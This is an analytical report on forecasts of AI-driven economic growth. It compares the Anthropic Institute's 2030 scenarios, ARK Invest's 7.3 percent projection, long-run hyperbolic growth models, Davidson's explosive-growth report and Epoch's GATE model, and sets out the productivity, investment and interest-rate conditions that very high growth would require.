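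Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, gets similar results with a different method, projecting recent trends in investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery, which hosted a talk by him, his central estimate is that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

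None of these forecasts comes close to the four extra percentage points a year that very high growth would require. A forecast would reach that figure only if AI did much more of the economy's work or if the calculation included other sources of growth.

### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

Korinek and colleagues apply the task method to much more powerful AI. They describe three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without assigning probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude, published the paper in September 2026. The company has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be, although the paper states that the views are the researchers' own.

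In the table, "work" means the tasks that people did before AI, weighted by wages. The figures for work, cost and output are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| All work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
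| Fall in the cost of each task done with AI | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7 percent | +3.1 percent | +13.4 percent |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3 percent | +13.8 percent | +56.3 percent |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
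| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share of income | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI does 4 percent of the work, compared with his 4.6 percent, and cuts labour costs by about as much as in his estimate. The main difference is that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over a decade.

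Output rises by more than total factor productivity because automation requires more computers and other equipment. In all three scenarios, this additional capital contributes more to output than the productivity gain does. The results therefore depend heavily on how readily investors can supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital, which makes output in the extreme scenario 32 percent higher than without AI. Output would be 21 percent higher if the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, and 43 percent higher if unlimited capital were available at today's return.

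Their assumption is somewhat generous, since five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital. They argue that companies can raise money worldwide for computing capacity and build it in a year or two. The waits for grid connections and chip factories described above suggest that construction could take longer.

The extreme scenario also requires very rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of American work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year. The formula implies that today's 1.4 percent has raised total factor productivity by only about 0.3 percent so far, too little to stand out in the official figures.

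The scenarios differ little before 2028, but AI adoption could distinguish them sooner. According to the paper's adoption curves, people would use AI for about 1.9 percent of all work by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one.

Growth of 15 percent would be hard to sustain from this source alone. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, so that share could at most roughly double. After that, growth would depend on larger savings on each task or on other technologies.

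The scenarios also cover only the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world grew as usual, the extreme scenario would raise world growth from 3 percent to a little over 6 percent. World growth would reach the 7 percent threshold only if AI also raised growth in other countries.

In this fast-growth scenario, total labour income is nearly the same as it would have been without AI, so almost the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

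Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was output 8.6 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The result reflects what people expect of AI, but it doesn't make that scenario more likely.

The survey answers also depended on the wording. When people in cognitive occupations judged a list of eight tasks, their median answers implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but when they were asked about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 percent of their working hours. Using the lower figure, with the other median answers unchanged, would reduce the gain in total factor productivity from about 4.7 percent to 1.8 percent.

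### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

The model includes research through an idea production function, but AI speeds up that research only by raising total output. The share of output spent on research rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so if AI raises output by 32 percent in a given year, research spending is also 32 percent higher.

More research has a small effect at first because it raises the growth rate of ideas rather than their level. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year. With 10 percent more research, it would grow by about 1.84 percent, so after one year it would be only 0.17 percent larger than otherwise. In the extreme scenario, most of the additional output arrives after 2027, which leaves little time for the gains to build up.

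| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of ideas in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.07 percent | +0.20 percent | +0.61 percent |

Labour productivity therefore rises by well under 1 percent through research, even in the extreme scenario. If research spending stayed 32 percent higher permanently, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades.

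Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound". New ideas in the model make workers more productive but don't improve AI or automate more tasks. The scenarios fix AI's abilities in advance, so the feedback loops described earlier can't operate. In the model, research also gains only as much from AI as the average industry does, although much research is the kind of cognitive work AI does best.

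A direct boost to research would make a much larger difference. If AI doubled research effort at the start of 2027, the same equation would put the stock of ideas about 4.5 percent ahead by the start of 2030, more than seven times the gain in the extreme scenario. Slow experiments could prevent such a rapid increase, but the comparison shows that the extreme scenario's gain is small both because of how AI enters the model and because the period is short.

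### New products, robots and other technologies

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for claiming to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important channels. The objection is fair about the scope of his claim, because the basic formula counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products such as the first effective drug for a disease or a battery that makes a new kind of vehicle possible.

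The gains these forecasts leave out may not be large within ten years. In the earlier example, AI doubled the real value of medicines in a decade and added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. That is almost three times Acemoglu's estimate but less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Many of the gains from new medicines and battery materials would also come after the forecasts end.

Korinek and colleagues leave out robots, which is a more important omission for the next decade and the main reason they stop their scenarios in 2030. The same formula gives a rough idea of what robots could add. Suppose that by some later date robots could do half of the work in the other occupations, that firms used them for 40 percent of it, and that each task became 36 percent cheaper, as in the substantial scenario. This would require robots far more reliable than today's, and would add 2 percent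 to total factor productivity, on top of the 3 percent from AI in cognitive work.

Progress in other technologies can also change the inputs to these projections. Cheaper electricity would make AI profitable for more tasks, and better robot hands would expose more physical work to automation. Forecasters who take each input from a separate study of today's technology miss these connections.

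## Projections of 7 percent and more, and what they require

ARK Invest, an American asset manager, expects world output to be growing by 7.3 percent a year by 2030, against 3.1 percent in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast it uses for comparison. It bases this projection, which is much higher than the task-based forecasts, on connections between technologies, which those forecasts mostly leave out. Other researchers arrive at growth rates of 30 percent or more by extending very long historical trends or by modelling AI as a replacement for human labour.

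### How ARK Invest reaches 7.3 percent

In *The Great Acceleration*, ARK Invest's chief futurist, Winton (2026), bases the projection on five technologies: AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains (shared digital ledgers that record payments and contracts) and multiomic sequencing (which reads several kinds of biological data, such as DNA, RNA and proteins). ARK's *Platforms Of Innovation* calls all five emerging general-purpose technologies.

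Winton expects investment in these technologies to add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth on its own. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Part of the projection | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| IMF forecast | 3.1 percent |
| Investment in the five technologies | 1.9 points |
| All other effects | 2.3 points |
| ARK's projection | 7.3 percent |

Winton publishes no model for the 1.9 points and no breakdown of the 2.3. He describes four ways a new technology raises output: companies invest in it, the investment earns more than older investments did, paid services replace unpaid work, and people use the time they save for something more productive. A robotaxi, for example, turns unpaid driving into a service that counts as output, and carries passengers about eight times as far as a private car travels.

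The investment figure is high but not impossible. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, chief executive Cathie Wood expects technology investment to rise to 12 percent of output. She compares today's level to the car boom of the early 1900s, which reached 3 to 4 percent. If investment rose by 8 percent of output at once, the extra investment would have to return about 24 percent a year before depreciation to add 1.9 points to growth. Ordinary capital returns about 13 percent, assuming a capital share of 0.4 and capital worth three years of output.

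Spending on data centres would supply only a small part of this growth. Wood expects it to rise from $500 billion a year to $1.4 trillion by 2030. Spread over four years, that increase would directly add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth.

### What the convergence measure counts

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) reports that Convergence Network Strength, a measure of how much the technologies help each other, rose 35 percent in 2025. ARK's staff calculate it by scoring how far progress in each technology is likely to speed up growth in another, then dividing the sum of the scores by the highest possible total.

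The 35 percent rise is in ARK's score, not in output or the pace of invention. A score that went from 20 to 27 out of 100 would also have risen 35 percent, and ARK gives no formula for converting the score into growth. The scores are also judgements about the future. For example, one of the new links in 2025 was between AI and reusable rockets, which could carry AI chips into orbit, where sunlight would power them. Winton estimates that computing in orbit would cost about 30 percent more than on the ground at current launch costs. It would become 25 percent cheaper only at the launch costs he expects later.

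Wood also thinks AI could cut the cost of developing a drug from $2.4 billion to about $700 million within four years. At the industry's median pace, a drug that enters trials in 2026 would finish them in about 2034, so nobody could confirm such a fall within those four years.

The network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also adds up links between technologies, but each of its coefficients is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Outsiders can dispute or remeasure these coefficients, which they can't do with ARK's scores.

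### A robot in every home

Winton works out one case in detail, the humanoid robot that does housework. An average American homeowner pays about $2,600 a year for household help and does unpaid work worth about $65,000 at average wages. ARK estimates that a robot would add about $62,000 a year to measured output:

| Source | Output per robot per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase of the robot, spread over its life | $20,000 |
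| Electricity and maintenance for existing housework | $3,600 |
| Paid work that the owner does in half of the time saved | $31,000 |
| Housework that nobody would otherwise do | $7,100 |

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration* puts the robot's life at five years and claims that growth would rise from 2–3 percent to 5–6 percent if 80 percent of households bought one within five years. The arithmetic is right, because robots in all 90 million owner-occupied homes would raise American output by about 20 percent, and 80 percent of that gain spread over five years would add about three points a year to growth.

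The inputs are much less certain. Winton bases the robot's price on what people might be willing to pay, which is $20,000 a year for five years, or about $100,000. Competition would probably bring the price closer to the cost of making the robot. At a price of $30,000, the first row of the table falls to $6,000. If owners also spent all the time they saved on leisure, each robot would add less than $17,000 to output, and the effect on American growth would fall from three percentage points a year to about 0.8.

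The plan also requires 72 million robots for American homes in five years, or more than 14 million a year. Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible worldwide by the end of 2030, and only if demand surged. Even if manufacturers could build enough robots, most of the gain would be a one-time increase in the level of output, so the boost to growth would end once households had their robots. Some of the gain would also come from statisticians counting housework that people already do without pay.

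### The step from 0.6 to 3 percent

ARK also argues from history. Wood points out that world output grew by 0.6 percent a year in the four centuries before 1900 and by 3 percent a year in the 125 years since, a fivefold rise in the growth rate. Winton's chart shows three earlier growth rates of 0.037, 0.14 and 0.3 percent. Growth of 7.3 percent would be about 2.4 times the 3 percent rate, an increase within the range of the earlier ones.

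Averages over centuries make the last step look more sudden than it was. Angus Maddison, whose data ARK uses, estimated that world output grew by about 0.9 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, 2.1 percent between 1870 and 1913, 1.8 percent between 1913 and 1950, and 4.9 percent between 1950 and 1973, when population was growing quickly and Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. The rise from under 1 percent to about 3 percent took more than a century, while ARK expects a larger increase, in percentage points, in about four years.

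Two years earlier, ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) made nearly the same forecast, that growth could accelerate to more than 7 percent during the following seven years. World output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). If those forecasts are right, growth would have to average almost 10 percent from 2028 to 2030 for the second half of the decade to average 7 percent, as Winton expects.

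Wood has since moved the period forward. iProUP's *La tecnología podría duplicar el crecimiento de la economía global* reports that her September 2026 letter to investors forecast growth of 7 percent or more over the next five years, with productivity rising 5 to 6 percent a year.

ARK also has a financial interest in the forecast. It manages funds that invest only in what it calls disruptive innovation, and Winton ends his explanation of the forecast by urging everyone to hold such investments. This is a reason to want the missing calculations, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Without those calculations, the 7.3 percent figure is an opinion supported by one worked example and a historical comparison.

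### Growth over thousands of years

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer modeled the long acceleration more formally. He assumed that more people have more ideas, and that before modern times better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Under these assumptions, population grows at a rate proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, fits the estimates for most of human history reasonably well.

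Kremer also had a test that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations. By about 1500 the largest of them, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. His model predicts this order, although four or five regions are a small sample and they differed in much besides population.

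Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry). Each had a roughly constant growth rate, and each new mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the last. Hanson concludes that the pattern weakly suggests another mode within a century, in which output would double in days. ARK's chart is a milder version of this idea. But there have been only two such transitions, too few to establish whether another will come or how large it would be.

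David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to world output over about 12,000 years in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as evidence that long-run history doesn't favour steady growth, not as a forecast, since output can't be infinite. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the equation predicts.

The old data are a serious weakness in all of this work. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so researchers estimate ancient populations from scattered evidence and often assume that people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that such data can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed while incomes have risen, which ended the feedback that Kremer described.

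### AI in place of a growing population

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson asked whether AI could restart that feedback. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year at some time before 2100.

His argument depends on which inputs grow when output grows. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output with the same technology. If the larger economy also finds more new ideas, output more than doubles. Once birth rates fell, higher output no longer brought more workers. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the connection, because a richer economy can build more of these systems.

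Davidson compared this account with two others. In one, growth in rich countries stays near its average of the past 150 years. In the other, nobody understands growth well enough to rely on either trend. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace people in nearly all work, but that slower growth was plausible too.

Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, has since developed the main reason for doubt in his own research. In his model of research teams, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from the tasks it can. Davidson's argument depends on AI workers being able to do almost everything, while Jones's calculations concern the economy before that point. The two are therefore compatible, and they differ mostly on how long partial automation lasts.

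Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and identified three ways AI could raise growth about tenfold. AI workers could restore the feedback from output to labour, as in Davidson's report. Their number could also grow very quickly, because factories can make chips much faster than people can raise and educate children. And automating much of the economy in a short time would itself raise output sharply. If output rose tenfold over ten years, growth would average 26 percent a year for that decade, even if growth then returned to normal.

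They also weighed nine objections:

- Governments may restrict AI or its uses.
- Land, energy or other fixed inputs may hold output back.
- Automation may proceed slowly.
- Developers may fail to make AI systems do what people intend.
- Research may be harder than expected.
- Official statistics may miss the gains.
- Customers may prefer goods and services that people provide.
- Earlier technologies did not have such an effect.
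- Growth must eventually meet physical limits.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of these objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. They counted regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation among the open questions, and the evidence from drug trials, robots and construction is least encouraging on those three. The objection from earlier technologies is weaker against their argument, because steam, electricity and computing left most tasks to people. It is stronger against ARK, which expects 7 percent growth within a few years, while people still do most physical work.

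### The GATE model

Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI later built these ideas into a simulation. *GATE* (2025) works in a cycle:

1. Investors divide output between consumption, ordinary equipment, computer chips and research on AI software.
2. More chips and better software increase the amount of useful computation available.
3. The computation used to train AI systems determines what share of tasks they can do.
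4. The computation left to run them determines how many AI workers there are.
5. Those workers raise output, which pays for the next round of investment.

The model allows for some delay, because building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly. With its default settings, growth becomes very high long before AI can do every task.

That result depends heavily on step 3. Nobody knows how much computation would be enough to automate half of all tasks, or all of them, so users choose a value. The simulation also assumes that more computation eventually brings every ability the economy needs, including robot control, for which suitable training data may be scarcer than chips. The simulated investors correctly foresee the future and plan for it. With the default settings, they invest far more in AI from the start than real companies do, so either real investors are making an enormous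 mistake or the model leaves out something they know about. GATE can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are to be true.

### Surveys of forecasters

Most forecasters do not expect growth like this soon. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about four in five people in each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the world would change little by the end of 2030. Several years of 7 percent growth would be hard to reconcile with so little change, but the question was not about output, and one year of such growth might not look very different to most people.

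AI researchers have been more open to a sudden change, at least once machines can do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of that point. The survey is old, and its respondents knew more about AI than about economic growth.

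In October 2026, Jack Clark said the American economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The figure came from the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, in which growth reaches 15 percent. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* notes that the scenario is not a prediction.

### What interest rates imply

Investors who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expected growth should raise interest rates. The saving equation given earlier, turned round, shows by how much:

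return on saving = impatience + η × growth of consumption per person

Suppose impatience is 2 percent, population grows by 1 percent, and consumption grows in line with output. If η is 1, raising world growth from 3 to 7 percent raises the return after inflation from 4 to 8 percent. If η is 2, the return rises from 6 to 14 percent. The equation usually predicts interest rates higher than actual ones, so the increase of four to eight points is a better guide than the predicted levels.

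Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). They found that long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. The low rates of early 2023 therefore suggested that bond investors did not expect AI to transform growth in the next few decades. Fear that AI might kill everyone does not explain the low rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, which would push rates up.

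*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines long-term American interest rates in the days and weeks around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. It finds that rates usually fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Rates should have risen if investors had taken each new model as a sign of much faster growth. The study covers few releases, however, and other news also moves interest rates.

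Bond prices are useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong, but this evidence is not conclusive. If people fear that AI will take their jobs, they may save more and push interest rates down even while growth rises. Most investors would also have to wait many years to profit from a correct forecast about 2045. High share prices for AI companies do not by themselves show that investors expect faster economic growth, because a company can earn enormous profits by taking business from others while the economy grows at its usual rate.

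Wood's interest rate forecast is low for the growth she expects. Asianet Newsable's *Cathie Wood Says AI Could Drive Global GDP Growth Above 7%* reports that she expects long-term rates of 5 to 7 percent and growth of 6 to 8 percent before adjusting for inflation. If that growth range and her forecast of more than 7 percent real growth refer to the same economy, inflation would be close to zero or negative. Lenders would then earn 5 to 7 percent after inflation, less than the 8 to 14 percent in the calculation above.

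### Productivity growth

Whatever starts very high growth, growth accounting sets conditions for it to continue. When capital grows at the same rate as output,

growth of total factor productivity = (1 − capital share) × (growth of output − growth of labour)

With a capital share of 0.4 and labour growth of 1 percent a year, world growth of 3 percent requires productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year. Growth of 7 percent requires productivity growth of 3.6 percent, three times as much, and growth of 30 percent requires 17.4 percent. Productivity in American business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Wood's 5 to 6 percent refers to output per worker, which corresponds to total growth of 6 to 7 percent when labour grows by 1 percent.

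Research effort would have to grow very quickly to produce this productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply returns to research, r, of 0.32. At that value, productivity growth of 3.6 percent a year requires research effort to grow by about 11 percent a year, and productivity growth of 17.4 percent requires about 54 percent.

AI could easily provide the 11 percent if there were no bottlenecks. Suppose AI did 5 percent of research and its effort grew tenfold a year, roughly the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*. Total research effort would then grow by 12 percent a year. With the bottlenecks described earlier, AI doing only 5 percent of research would soon add almost nothing, so its share would have to keep rising.

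A higher capital share makes the condition much easier to meet. If machines did so much of the work that the capital share reached 0.8, growth of 7 percent would need productivity growth of only 1.2 percent, the same rate the world now needs for growth of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent would need productivity growth of 5.8 percent. This is why projections of explosive growth nearly always assume that machines replace most labour. Some models produce explosive growth from a different assumption. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, for example, every machine improves as fast as computers do.

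### Investment

Fast growth also takes a great deal of equipment. The share of output that an economy must invest is

investment share = capital-output ratio × (growth + depreciation)

The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by yearly output. If the ratio stays at 3 and capital depreciates 5 percent a year, an economy must invest 24 percent of its output to grow 3 percent a year. Growth of 7 percent requires 36 percent, which is high, but China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for years. Growth of 15 percent requires 60 percent, and growth of 30 percent requires 105 percent, which is impossible even if people consumed nothing.

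The capital-output ratio would therefore have to fall. If the world could invest 40 percent of its output, growth of 15 percent would require a ratio of 2, and growth of 30 percent would require a ratio of about 1.1. American factories already have a ratio of about 2.1, according to the figures that Davidson and Hadshar used, but houses, roads and power stations raise the average.

Machines that run for more of the day would lower the ratio. Wood estimates that people drive their cars for 4 to 5 percent of the day, while a robotaxi could be in use for 50 to 60 percent. A city could provide the same journeys with far fewer vehicles. Factories and offices could gain too if robots worked at night, though those that already run several shifts would gain less.

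Chips and robots wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, which raises the investment needed for growth. If depreciation rose from 5 to 10 percent a year, growing at 7 percent would require investing 51 percent of output at a capital-output ratio of 3. An economy that relied on short-lived machines would therefore have to produce much more per unit of capital to grow quickly.

### Growth in a few countries or in all of them

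World growth is an average in which large economies count for more. If a group of leading countries produces a share w of world output and the rest grow by 3 percent, the leaders must grow by

(world growth − 3 × (1 − w)) / w

At market exchange rates, the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, and the United States and China together produce about 40 percent. The IMF adjusts the weights in its world growth figures for lower prices in poorer countries, which reduces the American share to about 15 percent.

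| Leaders' share of world output | Leaders' growth for 7 percent world growth | For 15 percent | For 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 30 percent | 83 percent | 183 percent |
| 25 percent | 19 percent | 51 percent | 111 percent |
| 40 percent | 13 percent | 33 percent | 71 percent |
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent | 48 percent |

For the United States alone to raise world growth to 7 percent, its economy would have to grow by 19 percent a year at market exchange rates, which is more than in Anthropic's extreme scenario. With a capital share of 0.4, that would require productivity growth of about 11 percent a year. With a capital-output ratio of 3, the country would also have to invest 72 percent of its output, although it could fund some of that investment by borrowing from abroad.

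The growth rate required of the leading economies falls over time because their share of world output rises. If the United States grew by 19 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, after ten years it would produce almost 60 percent of world output, measured at today's prices, and world growth would be about 12 percent a year.

Other countries would probably also grow faster than 3 percent, since fast-growing economies import more. The IMF has already raised its forecasts for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. But the gains are narrow so far. Khaleej Times reports that 32 countries account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in the April forecast.

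Current growth rates show how far the large economies are from these conditions. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* gives 2026 growth forecasts of 2.3 percent for the United States, 1.4 percent for the European Union, 4.5 percent for China and 7.4 percent for India. Only India is above 7 percent, and it can still adopt technology that richer countries developed long ago.

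### The fastest national growth on record

Thirteen economies grew by 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years after 1950, according to *The Growth Report* (2008) by the Commission on Growth and Development, an international panel of economists and policymakers. These economies include Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore, Brazil and Botswana. China grew by almost 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978.

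These economies show that factories, roads and power stations can expand at such rates, and that a country can save enough to pay for them. But most grew by importing existing machines and methods, and by moving people from farms into factories and offices. The richest countries can't copy a more productive economy because there isn't one. To grow as fast, they would need AI and robots to provide the gains that South Korea and China got from foreign technology and new industrial workers. If that happened, poorer countries could again copy the richest ones, and world growth might rise further.

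No large economy has sustained growth of 15 percent a year for decades, and growth of 30 percent has occurred mainly in special cases. Guyana's output rose by more than 60 percent in 2022, when foreign companies expanded oil production off its coast. A small country can import almost all the equipment it needs, but the world as a whole has to make its own.

Steady world growth at each rate requires the following conditions, assuming labour growth of 1 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and returns to research of 0.32.

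| Condition | 7 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth, capital share 0.4 | 3.6 percent | 8.4 percent | 17.4 percent |
| Yearly productivity growth, capital share 0.8 | 1.2 percent | 2.8 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Yearly growth of research effort, capital share 0.4 | 11 percent | 26 percent | 54 percent |
| Yearly growth of research effort, capital share 0.8 | 4 percent | 9 percent | 18 percent |
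| Share of output invested, capital-output ratio 3 | 36 percent | 60 percent | 105 percent (impossible) |
| Highest capital-output ratio if 40 percent of output is invested | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Growth of leaders with 40 percent of world output, if the rest grow by 3 percent | 13 percent | 33 percent | 71 percent |
| Nearest national precedent | 13 economies for 25 years or more | China in its best single years | Small oil producers during a boom |
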